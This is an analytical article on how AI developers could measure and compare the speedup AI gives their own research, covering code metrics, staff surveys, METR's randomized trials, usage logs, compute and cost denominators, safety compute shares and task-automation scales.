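Some of the new code does new things that hardly anyone needed. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90 percent of a company's code, its engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. A reader objected that this could only be true if the quality of merged code had fallen a lot, and that good organizations hold developers responsible for what they merge. The objection doesn't fully answer Redwood's point, because well-written code can still be unimportant. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR will now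 redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

Low-value code still has some value, and Kwa suggests a way to put a lower bound on it. If AI makes a task 25 times faster and a researcher chooses to do it, each hour the task would have taken by hand should be worth at least 1/25 as much as an hour of the work they gave up. This holds only if researchers choose sensibly, and not for fun or because their employer wants to see AI in use. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for lines of code. Meta expected 65 percent of the engineers in one unit to write 75 percent of their code with AI in 2026, according to MobileSyrup. A target like that gives engineers a reason to produce AI-written code whether or not they need it, so a high figure from a firm with a target is weaker evidence of useful work.

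Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of Kwa's analysis, agrees that Anthropic's researchers could plausibly be twice as productive, but he thinks Kwa relies too much on one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times wordier and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold and, in Rush's words, "the argument falls apart". Kwa's formula converts a 2.5-fold increase into an uplift of 1.58. Rush is also more worried than Kwa about which staff the figure covers.

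The estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22 if AI makes researchers even 1.3 times faster at everything besides coding. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5. Greenblatt's guess, in his post about Mythos Preview, was about 1.55. Rush's scenario is close to Greenblatt's guess even though it starts from the eightfold figure, so the disagreement seems to be mostly about how much of the code is real.

### Two firms, one code figure

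Suppose firms A and B both report eight times as much code per contributor, and the new code is as concise and useful as the old. Before AI, coding took half of researchers' time at A but only 30 percent at B, where they spent longer designing experiments and interpreting results. Researcher uplift is therefore 8^0.5 = 2.83 at A and 8^0.3 = 1.87 at B. With the same exponent of 0.55 on labor, research runs 1.77 times as fast at A and 1.41 times as fast at B. Readers could not tell from the two announcements that A had gained nearly twice as much from AI.

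The elasticity can't close this gap. For values from 0.5 to 2, B's uplift stays between about 1.78 and 1.87, well below A's.

Wordier code at A could explain much of the gap between A and B. If A's code is 1.83 times wordier than before and B's isn't, A's uplift falls to about 2.1 and its research acceleration to 1.50. If both firms' code is wordier by that factor, B's acceleration also falls, to 1.28, and A keeps its lead.

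Firms can also report different code figures when AI speeds up their research equally. At firm C, coding used to take three quarters of researchers' time, and contributors now merge four times as much code. Its uplift is 4^0.75 = 2.83, the same as A's, though its reported increase in code is half as large. Firm D reports a sixfold increase in concise code, and coding took half of researchers' time there. Its uplift is lower than the original A's but higher than that of the A with wordy code, though it reports a smaller increase in code than either.

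| Firm | Reported code multiple | Coding share before AI | Wordiness factor | Researcher uplift | Research acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 50% | 1 | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| A, wordy code | 8 | 50% | 1.83 | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| B | 8 | 30% | 1 | 1.87 | 1.41 |
| C | 4 | 75% | 1 | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| D | 6 | 50% | 1 | 2.45 | 1.64 |

The table holds computing power fixed and, like Kwa, leaves out larger training runs. It also uses the same labor exponent for every firm, although a firm whose experiments need more chips would presumably gain less from the same uplift.

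A firm could estimate its own wordiness factor fairly easily, for instance by having an AI model strip unnecessary lines from samples of old and new code and comparing how much each sample shrinks. The coding share before AI is harder to estimate because it depends on how people spent their days in 2024 or earlier. A firm that kept no record of that would have to rely on their memories.

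## Do surveys, usage logs and randomized trials give comparable results?

Surveys, randomized trials and usage logs can give very different estimates of how much AI speeds up the same researchers. Developers can ask researchers how much AI helps them, run a randomized trial in which people do some tasks with AI and some without, or estimate the time saved using logs that tools keep automatically. The size of each method's error can also differ between firms.

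### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has surveyed its staff about productivity several times. Three of the surveys gave these results:

| Date | Respondents | Claude model | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Mainly Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | How much more they get done with AI, in bands of 20 percentage points | 50% more on average |
| Published February 2026 | 16 technical staff | Opus 4.6 | Productivity uplift from the model | Mean 152% more, median 100% more |
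| March 2026 | 130 staff on research teams | Mythos Preview | Output compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway | Median about 4 times as much |

Anthropic's survey averages rose from 1.5 to 2.5 and then 4 times the output without AI within seven months. Some of the rise is presumably real, because the models improved, but Anthropic also changed the sample, the question and the kind of average.

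For the August survey, Anthropic (2025) got 68 responses by posting in its internal chat channels and 64 by messaging 207 people on 20 teams. The answers weren't anonymous, and the company warns that staff may have exaggerated the benefits of its own product. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, has six options for getting more done and only one for getting less done. The top option is "more than 100 percent", so someone who gets slightly over twice as much done gives the same answer as someone who gets eight times as much done. Calculating a mean requires choosing a number for that option. Because 14 percent of respondents reported gains above 100 percent, counting them as 300 percent instead of 150 would raise the mean by 21 percentage points.

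For the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance jobs. Its previous surveys focused on the heaviest users of AI and produced higher estimates. Answers ranged from 30 to 700 percent, and the group was so small that removing the single 700 percent answer would lower the mean from 152 to about 115 percent.

One reader of Redwood Research's post on Mythos Preview concluded that the model was 59 percent better for productivity than Opus 4.6. The reader had divided the Mythos Preview survey's median of 4 by the Opus 4.6 survey's mean of 2.52. Dividing by the Opus 4.6 median of 2 instead gives an improvement of 100 percent. Neither figure is reliable, because the two groups surveyed, 130 people from research teams and 16 people from a deliberately broader mix of jobs, would probably give different answers even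 about the same model.

It is also unclear what the reported uplift of 4 measures. In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what staff reported. Redwood Research calculated that about 5.3 would be enough if uplift means everyone works that many times faster at everything. Anthropic's estimate makes more sense if respondents were giving a general impression rather than estimating a defined quantity. Anthropic later wrote that the true uplift was probably somewhat lower than 4, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition.

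### A survey with a safety decision attached

The Opus 4.6 survey was also meant to help Anthropic decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold. Respondents judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tooling. Eleven of the 16 thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the other five, concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met it.

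METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why this survey is weak evidence. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who saw a 45 percent chance and someone who saw no chance gave the same answer. The survey's title and first line told staff that their answers would help decide whether a stricter safety level applied, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk, and it counted a missing answer from one of them as a "no".

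METR considered the coarse answers a significant problem, and the framing, follow-ups and small sample minor problems. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either adding an option for a chance below 1 percent or letting respondents give any percentage.

Anthropic's next survey shows how much the follow-ups affect comparisons. Of 18 staff asked about Mythos Preview, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so within three months. Anthropic didn't follow up with them this time, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers. The count rose from zero of 16 for Opus 4.6 to five of 18 for Mythos Preview in the published conclusions, but it hardly changed in the first answers, from five of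 16 to five of 18.

Staff at different developers may have different reasons to overstate or understate how much AI speeds up their work. They may answer low if a high answer could lead to burdensome safety measures, or high if they are proud of the product. Two firms' surveys could therefore err in opposite directions even with the same wording.

### One questionnaire for many workplaces

The closest thing to a survey across AI developers is METR's survey of technical workers in general (METR, 2026). Between February and April 2026, METR put the same questions to 349 workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. METR would like someone to repeat the survey inside the major AI companies.

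The survey distinguishes gains in speed from gains in value. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, while value is how much more useful a person's work has become to them, their team or their managers. For example, if a researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI helps with nothing else, the speed gain is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9. The gain in value may be tiny if nobody needed the website.

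Respondents to METR's survey reported a median speed gain of 3x. METR also asked about value in three ways: how long it would have taken to produce the same value without AI, how many copies of the respondent without AI the team would need, and what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI. The medians for value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Two of the questions should have had roughly equivalent answers but didn't. If one firm asked about speed and another about value, the first could report twice the uplift even if nothing else differed.

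METR's employees reported lower gains in value from AI than any other group in the survey. They may know more about METR's earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them, and may have corrected or overcorrected for it. They may also do work that AI helps with less. METR weakly favors the explanation that their answers are closer to the truth. If so, survey bias depends partly on what a firm's staff know about such findings, and would differ between firms even if they used identical questionnaires.

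METR and Redwood Research also disagree with the usual practice of surveying a broad sample of staff. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, because they may be less biased about it than the workers themselves. Redwood Research would rather hear from employees who understand the different definitions of uplift and have thought about AI forecasting than from an unbiased sample. Either approach might improve one firm's estimate, but two firms would have to use the same one for their estimates to be comparable.

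### METR's randomized trials

In a randomized trial, people do some of their work without AI, so nobody has to imagine what working without it would be like. METR's 2025 trial ran from February to June. The open-source developers in it thought AI had sped them up, but it had slowed them down. According to DX's *METR study on how AI affects developer productivity*, the developers had at least five years of experience on their projects and moderate experience with AI tools. They listed real issues and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each issue.

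Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* reports that the trial had 16 developers and 246 tasks. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but felt like 80 to the developers. They worked at 0.84 times their normal speed and thought they were working at 1.25 times, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

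The gap between estimated and measured speed in METR's trial isn't a reliable way to correct other surveys. Dividing Anthropic's survey figure of 4 by the ratio of 1.5 gives 2.7, while subtracting the difference of 0.4 gives 3.6, and the trial doesn't show which is right. Anthropic's researchers may also misjudge their speed by a different amount. Anthropic argued that AI did badly in METR's trial on the kinds of tasks its employees said they kept for themselves, such as those that need a lot of unwritten context.

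In August 2025, METR started a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR (2026) believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but that the trial gives an unreliable estimate of how much.

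The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Among those who did, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would have taken 20 hours without it, and another finished none of the tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

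Holding back a few tasks from a trial can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take five hours by hand and four with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten would take 80 hours by hand and 36 with AI, a speedup of 2.2. If the developer submits only the first eight, the measured speedup will be 1.25.

So while surveys probably overestimate uplift, trials of this kind now probably underestimate it. The underestimate is probably larger at firms where AI helps more, because their staff lose more by working without it. If staff at a firm with a true speedup of 3 kept the tasks AI helps with most out of the trial, the firm could measure a smaller speedup than a firm with a true speedup of 2.

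It is also hard to measure how long each task took when agents work in parallel, because developers often do something else while an agent finishes. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives this as one reason the method has become unreliable. Handing out tasks one at a time may also hide some of the benefit of running several agents at once.

Even a trial without these problems would need many participants. METR's confidence interval for the 47 new developers ran from 15 percent less time to 9 percent more. If two firms each ran a trial with that precision, their results would have to differ by about a fifth before we could be confident that the difference wasn't due to chance.

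METR is considering several other designs. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but more people might refuse to join and the results would be less precise. Giving everyone the same tasks solves the problem of task choice and would let two firms' staff do identical work, but those tasks may not resemble their normal work. Participants would still differ in skill, and Chan and colleagues warn that the measured effect of AI depends on skill.

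### What usage logs leave out

Usage logs cover far more work than a trial can and don't rely on anyone's memory. Anthropic found from its logs that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and that debugging's share of sessions fell by nearly half in seven months. But to estimate how much the work was worth, the company had to compare the tasks with freelance job postings.

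Usage logs alone aren't enough to estimate a speedup, because they record what people did with AI but not what the same people would have done without it. A firm can compare its logs with those from an earlier period, as Anthropic did when it reported that its engineers merged 67 percent more code changes per day after it adopted Claude Code. But if Anthropic also hired better engineers or hurried to finish a product, some of the increase would be due to those factors.

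Another option is to have an AI model estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) tried this on 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven METR technical staff in January 2026. A model read a condensed version of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts without AI. METR divided this by the time the person had spent, counting each ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. The speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times.

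METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true uplift. In a check against 34 human estimates, the model usually gave longer times than people. The logs also leave out meetings and other work done without AI, so the uplift for the whole job is lower. The method also misses some of the time people spend with the agent, such as half an hour reading its code without typing.

Several of the staff also estimated their own speedups on the same work, and every estimate was below the figure from the logs. METR has found people's own estimates to be too high compared with the results of a trial, and lower than estimates from logs.

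If two firms used the same model with the same instructions, the model's errors would partly cancel in a comparison, but differences in how staff use AI would remain. The person with the highest speedup at METR ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.52. A firm that encourages people to run many agents would probably get a higher speedup figure, even if much of the extra work had little value.

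The share of work that people would not have done without AI can also differ. In Anthropic's August 2025 survey, it was 27 percent of the work done with Claude. In a small sample of one METR employee's work, it was about 47 percent of the estimated time the work would have taken without AI. If two firms had these shares and both measured a speedup of 4, counting only the work people would have done anyway would reduce their figures to 2.9 and 2.1.

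### How survey researchers compare different groups

Survey researchers often compare groups that use the same answers to mean different things. People in one country may call their health "good" when people in another would call the same health "fair". Researchers have developed several ways to deal with this, and AI developers could use them too.

The simplest way to make two firms' surveys more comparable is for both to ask identically worded questions in the same order, offer the same answers, choose respondents by the same rule and make the same promise of anonymity. That would remove differences like the one between METR's questions on speed and value. It wouldn't help if the staff understood the words differently, for instance if "valuable" meant publishable at one firm and useful for the next product at the other.

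Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of invented people, whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. Staff at both firms might read about Dana, who used to spend two days a week on coding and three on other research. With AI, the same coding takes her half a day, and she uses the time saved for extra experiments, about half of which turn out to be useful. Respondents estimate the factor by which AI has multiplied the value of her work, then do the same for their own.

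| | Median rating for Dana | Median rating for own work | Own work relative to Dana's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Firm B | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Firm A's staff report a higher uplift for themselves than the other firm's staff do, but they also give a higher one to Dana, the person in the vignette. Relative to their ratings of Dana, the two firms report the same uplift. This correction assumes that everyone understands Dana's situation in the same way and judges her as they judge themselves. It also can't correct mistaken beliefs about one's own work. The vignette tells staff how long Dana's code takes, but they have to estimate how long their own tasks would have taken without AI, which developers in METR's first trial got wrong.

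Researchers can correct mistakes in survey answers by also measuring uplift directly for some of the respondents and using the results to calibrate the survey. Suppose staff at firm A report an average uplift of 3.0, but in a trial with some of them, those who reported 3.0 have an actual uplift of 1.5. The firm would then halve all its survey answers. At firm B, the reported average is 2.4 and those who reported 2.4 have an actual uplift of 1.8, so the firm would multiply its answers by 0.75. The corrected averages are 1.5 for A and 1.8 for B, which reverses the ranking.

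Calibrating a survey against a trial requires both to measure the same quantity in the same people. METR knows of only one study on AI and productivity that has done this, its own trial from early 2025. Each firm would also need its own correction, because the low answers from METR's staff suggest that the survey error differs between organizations.

### A design that two developers could both run

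Two developers could combine the three methods in one exercise. An outside organization would run it at both firms in the same month, using the same materials:

1. Survey: 150 randomly chosen research staff at each firm anonymously answer METR's questions on value, a question on speed and a few vignettes. This takes 20 minutes.
2. Logs: each firm runs the same program on its usage logs and shares only totals, such as hours worked with AI, the number of agents running at once and the share of time spent on each type of task. The organization uses these to check whether the people in the trial work in the same way as their colleagues.
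3. Trial: 50 of the survey's respondents at each firm take part for two weeks. The organization picks their tasks from the team's existing plans, so that they can't hold any back, and divides them into two bundles. Participants use the firm's current AI one week and an older model the other, in random order. Colleagues who don't know which AI they used rate how much useful work they finished each week.

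The older model should be the same at both firms. An open-weight model would be suitable because both firms could download it rather than use a competitor's service. Participants would probably mind using an older model less than having no AI. The trial wouldn't show how much AI helps compared with none, but the shared baseline would still make the firms' results comparable. Measuring a whole week's output would also allow participants to run several agents at once.

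For each firm, the organization would divide the uplift it measured in the trial by the uplift the same people reported in the survey, then use that ratio to correct everyone else's survey answers. It could keep the survey anonymous by linking people's trial and survey results with codes that the firm never sees.

The survey would take 50 hours of staff time at each firm, and the trial would take more. If 50 people are half as productive during a week with the older model, they lose the equivalent of 25 working weeks, or 1,000 hours. That is $150,000 at the $150 an hour METR paid in its first trial, and researchers at frontier developers presumably cost much more. The companies may be more reluctant to let an outsider see their research plans than to pay for the time. But there is some precedent for one outside organization assessing several developers in the same exercise. METR's *Frontier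 Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a joint pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents inside the companies.

The trial can only include work that people can finish in a week and colleagues can judge immediately, so the correction may be wrong for projects that last months, where people could overestimate AI's help by more or by less. If firm A's researchers spend most of their time on long projects and firm B's on short ones, B's corrected figure will be more accurate than A's, and the ranking could be wrong even after the correction. Asking researchers at both firms to estimate AI's uplift separately for short and long projects would at least show how much of each firm's figure depends on work that the trial couldn't measure.

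## Should figures be stated per researcher, per unit of compute or per dollar?

Even if two developers measure AI's contribution in the same way, they probably differ in size, so comparing them often requires dividing the contribution by a measure of size. The main options are the number of researchers, the amount of compute (the computing power of a firm's chips) and the money spent on research. The choice can determine which firm ranks higher.

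In the following example, "AI labor" is the number of extra human researchers a firm would need to do the same work without AI. A unit of compute could be any fixed amount, such as a thousand chips of one model.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Units of compute | 400 | 600 |
| Yearly research spending | $10 billion | $12 billion |
| AI labor, in researchers | 2,000 | 4,500 |
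| AI labor per human researcher | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| AI labor per unit of compute | 5 | 7.5 |
| AI labor per $1 billion | 200 | 375 |

A leads per researcher, while B leads per unit of compute and per dollar. Both firms could truthfully announce that they were ahead.

### Who counts as a researcher

Dividing by researchers keeps a firm from looking more automated just because it employs more people. But the result goes up when a firm cuts staff. If A laid off 200 researchers and its AI did the same amount of work as before, its AI labor per researcher would rise from 2.0 to 2.5. The figure also doesn't account for how much compute each researcher has, so one firm may get more AI labor per person than another only because it can afford to run more agents.

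A headcount includes each person once, however little research they do. Full-time equivalents, which official research statistics also use, measure the time people spend on research. If 400 of A's 1,000 researchers spend half their time on other work, A has 800 full-time equivalents. The difference matters most at firms where the same people do research and build products.

Firms also define research staff differently. Chan and colleagues would leave out business, marketing and legal staff, and anyone who builds products on top of existing models. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization, including support staff. Anthropic's twelve-month count of "active contributors" includes product engineers but leaves out researchers who only plan experiments and interpret results. It presumably also includes people who have left. A firm with 1,000 current contributors and another 150 who left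 during the year would then divide by 1,150 instead of 1,000, which would lower its output per contributor by 13 percent.

A firm's headcount may also leave out contractors, even those who work on research full time. If A had 500 contractors writing training tasks and checking models' answers, including them would lower its AI labor per researcher to 1.33. B would then be ahead on all three measures, if it had no such contractors itself.

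Three of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose bear on the choice of denominator, and one of them is headcount. A firm would report how many AI researchers each team has, how senior they are and how much their performance varies. It could estimate performance from salaries, code commits, completed goals or the compute each person is allowed to use. A falling headcount could mean that a few people with AI now do what used to take many, and that fewer people are left to check the work. A widening gap in performance could mean that AI helps some researchers much more than others.

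Headcount is weak evidence of automation because it also depends on funding and the job market. It may even rise while AI takes over most of the work, since people become more valuable for the tasks AI can't do. Outsiders can estimate total headcount and hiring trends from sites such as LinkedIn, but they can't see how people divide their time.

### Chips and what they run

Dividing by compute shows how much a firm gets out of its hardware. For example, OpenAI's record number of experiments per active experimenter may be partly due to its additional compute. Experiments per unit of compute would show whether the company was also running more experiments on the same hardware, though it could do that just by making each experiment smaller.

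Firms use different mixes of old and new chips, so comparing their compute requires a common unit. A popular one is the H100-equivalent, which expresses computing power as a number of Nvidia H100 chips, introduced in 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably had 1 million or more.

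Epoch AI converts chips by their peak speed, but how fast a chip runs an agent often depends on how quickly it reads its memory, so a new chip may be worth two H100s for one job and three for another. If B's chips are worth 600 units by peak speed but 900 for running agents, while A's are worth 400 either way, B's AI labor per unit falls from 7.5 to 5 and its lead disappears. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, recommend that firms publish their conversion ratios. Readers could then at least convert two firms' chips in the same way.

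A figure per unit of compute also depends on when the compute is counted. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million during 2025. Dividing the year's work by the compute at the end of the year gives a result roughly 40 percent lower than dividing by the year's average. The gap would be smaller for a firm whose compute grew more slowly.

Total compute also includes chips that don't provide AI labor, such as those used to train models, run experiments and serve customers. Suppose A uses 40 of its 400 units for research agents, and B uses 150 of its 600. Each unit that runs agents then provides AI labor worth 50 researchers at A and 30 at B. B still leads per unit of total compute because it uses a quarter of its chips for agents, while A uses a tenth.

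The second measure from Chan and colleagues, the distribution of compute use, would make this visible. A firm would report how much computation goes to each stage of training, to evaluation, to experiments, to running models for its own staff (internal inference) and to running them for customers. A shift toward internal inference could be a sign of automation, especially if internal inference grows faster than use by customers. If both grow equally fast, the firm may just be getting bigger. The categories may still not match between firms, because firms organize their research differently.

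Outsiders can estimate this distribution only roughly from what firms spend. Even the totals are uncertain for developers inside larger companies. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, which includes some customers' use of Gemini. DeepMind shares the other half with systems such as recommendation algorithms. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses somewhat less than half of the total, but it can't tell whether DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI. An outsider who assumed that DeepMind used 2.4 million H100-equivalents when it really used 1.2 million would understate its output per unit of compute by half.

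### Anthropic's compute for safety research

Anthropic has reported that about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development went to safety research in the week of July 13–20, 2026. Safety's share was about 12 percent within AI-driven research alone.

The second number, 12 percent, is the share of Anthropic's AI-driven research compute that went to safety, so it measures priorities within automated work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead reported that AI-driven research made up about 12 percent of the company's research compute, which would measure automation. We can work out an upper limit for that share from the published numbers. Safety work within AI-driven research can't use more compute than all safety work, which used about 6 percent of the total, so AI-driven research can have used at most about half.

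Anthropic considers its safety shares conservative. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company didn't count work that advances both safety and capabilities as safety research, and it left out the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous uses of its models. Anthropic also pointed out that safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute isn't a good guide to overall effort.

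Another firm with the same projects could report a much higher safety share by counting mixed work differently. Suppose that out of 1,000 units of research compute, 60 go to work that only improves safety, 100 to work that improves both safety and capabilities, and 840 to everything else. The safety share is 6 percent under Anthropic's rule, 11 percent if the firm splits mixed work equally, and 16 percent if it counts all mixed work as safety. Mixed work is common. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful.

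Dean and Larsen, under a rule similar to Anthropic's, count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. But they would have firms report shares of all compute, including chips that serve customers or sit idle. In their hypothetical disclosure, 64 percent of compute goes to capabilities research, 4 percent to other research and 4 percent to safeguard classifiers. The other research is 4 percent of all compute but 6 percent of research compute. If the firm counted the classifiers as part of that other research, the 6 percent would become 11 percent.

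Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count too much work as capabilities than too little. Their definition is meant for limiting capabilities compute, and a firm under such a limit would have a reason to relabel its capabilities work as something else. Their non-capabilities category can include some narrow product development as well as narrow safety work, so its share of the total isn't the share spent on safety.

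A single week may also be unusual. If safety research uses a constant 60 units of compute and a 200-unit training run ends, total research compute falls from 1,000 units to 800 and the safety share rises from 6 to 7.5 percent. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if developers coordinate to slow down, and a safety share could then rise without any additional safety research.

*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". That is more plausible for the number of chips than for the purpose of each job. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the disclosure, says outside checking would require the company to publish its category definitions with the figure and someone to rerun its classifier on a random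 sample of the work. This could show that Anthropic had applied its rules correctly, but a firm with different rules could pass the same check.

### What a dollar buys

Of the three denominators, only dollars cover both researchers and compute. A firm can improve its figure per researcher, but not its figure per dollar, just by replacing researchers with equally expensive compute. But firms pay different prices for the same things, and those prices change.

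By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 percent that year, according to Epoch AI. If A spends $7 billion of its $10 billion on compute and pays 30 percent more for the same chips, its total spending rises to $12.1 billion. Its AI labor per billion dollars falls from 200 to about 165, though its agents do as much as before. A competitor with a long-term contract at the old price would see no change. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, a price that Epoch AI thinks may include a large premium.

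Spending and capacity can also give different comparisons of the same two firms. Anthropic's cloud computing bill for 2025 was reportedly just over 40 percent of OpenAI's, but an internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's year-end data center capacity at about 70 percent of OpenAI's. If AI had done the same amount of research at both firms, Anthropic's figure would have been nearly 2.5 times OpenAI's per dollar but about 1.4 times OpenAI's per unit of capacity. One possible reason is that Anthropic's spending rose late in the year, so it had paid for only a few months of some of that capacity.

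Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs. An owner has to choose a transfer price, which is what one part of a company charges another. It could charge its AI laboratory what the chips cost to buy and run, or the higher price that outside customers pay. Suppose B owns its chips and has recorded them at a cost of $8 billion, but would have paid $20 billion to rent them. At the market price, its research spending rises from $12 billion to $24 billion and its AI labor per billion dollars falls to about 188, which moves it from well ahead of A to slightly behind. Even the cost of owning depends on accounting, since a firm that spreads the purchase price over six years records half as much per year as one that spreads it over three.

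Pay in shares causes a similar problem. A firm could leave shares out, count them at their value when it granted them, or count them at their current value. If each of B's 3,000 researchers held shares that had gained $2 million in value, using the current value would add $6 billion to B's original $12 billion and reduce its AI labor per billion dollars from 375 to 250.

The last of the three measures from Chan and colleagues is the capital share of research spending:

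capital share = (compute costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending) × 100

If AI takes over work that people used to do, compute should make up a larger share of total spending, which also includes labor and other costs. Measuring this share requires no estimate of how productive AI is, and firms already keep most of the necessary records for budgets and taxes. Chan and colleagues suggest that standard tax definitions of research could make it easier to compare companies.

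But the capital share can rise for reasons other than automation, such as bigger training runs, higher chip prices or waste. In the example with higher rents, A's capital share rises from 70 to 75 percent with no change in how it does research. The distribution of compute use would show whether the extra money went to training or to running agents. Paying staff in shares can lower the capital share. B recorded $12 billion in total spending, including $8 billion for compute, so its capital share was 67 percent. Counting the gain in share value as pay lowers that to 44 percent.

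Outsiders usually can't calculate the capital share from public reports. For instance, OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, but that includes the cost of serving customers, and the formula uses only the research part.

### Matching the denominator to the question

AI labor per researcher is the best of these figures for someone concerned about human control. Each researcher at A has more AI work to direct and check than each researcher at B, regardless of the firms' sizes. The count of researchers should include contractors who check AI's work and exclude staff who never do.

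Figures used to predict the effect of a limit on chips should be stated per unit of compute, counting only the compute that runs research agents. If each firm had to switch off 10 units of that compute, A would lose AI labor worth about 500 researchers and B about 300, assuming that the agents on those units do an average amount of work. The figures per unit of total compute, 5 for A and 7.5 for B, would wrongly suggest that B would lose more.

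Per-dollar figures suit questions about cost, such as how much another company would have to spend to catch up. For this purpose, all firms' chips should be valued at market prices, because that is what the other company would have to pay.

Totals are more useful for predicting how soon more capable models will arrive. Including AI labor, A has the equivalent of 3,000 researchers and B has 7,500. If AI labor is equivalent to human labor, the formula that Kwa took from Greenblatt implies that AI has made research 1.83 times as fast at A and 1.66 times as fast at B. Yet B's research is about twice as fast as A's overall. The exact ratio depends on how the formula's exponents weight labor and compute, but B is ahead under any weighting because it has more of both.

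## Can research work be classified the same way at every firm?

To report the share of its research that AI leads, a developer has to divide the research into tasks, grade each one and decide how much it counts. Anthropic's result for August 2026 was 26 percent. Another developer with equally good AI could get a very different number by dividing, grading or weighting the work differently.

### Epoch AI's task list

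Economists often study automation with O\*NET, a US government database of about 1,000 occupations and their tasks. O\*NET is too coarse for AI research. Its closest match to a researcher at a frontier developer is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

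Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list for AI research alone. It groups more than sixty tasks, drawn from earlier literature and brainstorming, into six categories that follow the research cycle. The fourth category, "Run", is divided into monitoring runs, operating the hardware, and keeping models available to users. One monitoring task is to catch problems during a training run and get it back on track.

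The list is meant to help forecasters track the automation of research directly. They usually extrapolate quantities that are easier to measure, such as computing power or the length of the software tasks AI can complete. They could use the list to see which parts of a researcher's job a rising benchmark score covers. Developers could also survey their researchers task by task or sort usage logs by task. If they all used the same list, their reports would be easier to compare.

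Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far it thinks current AI automates it. Anthropic later adopted this scale, with the levels labeled AL0 to AL5:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| AL1, marginal | Helps occasionally, for instance with looking things up | Work as they did before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of the steering and review everything |
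| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks | Direct closely, make the decisions and put the pieces together |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

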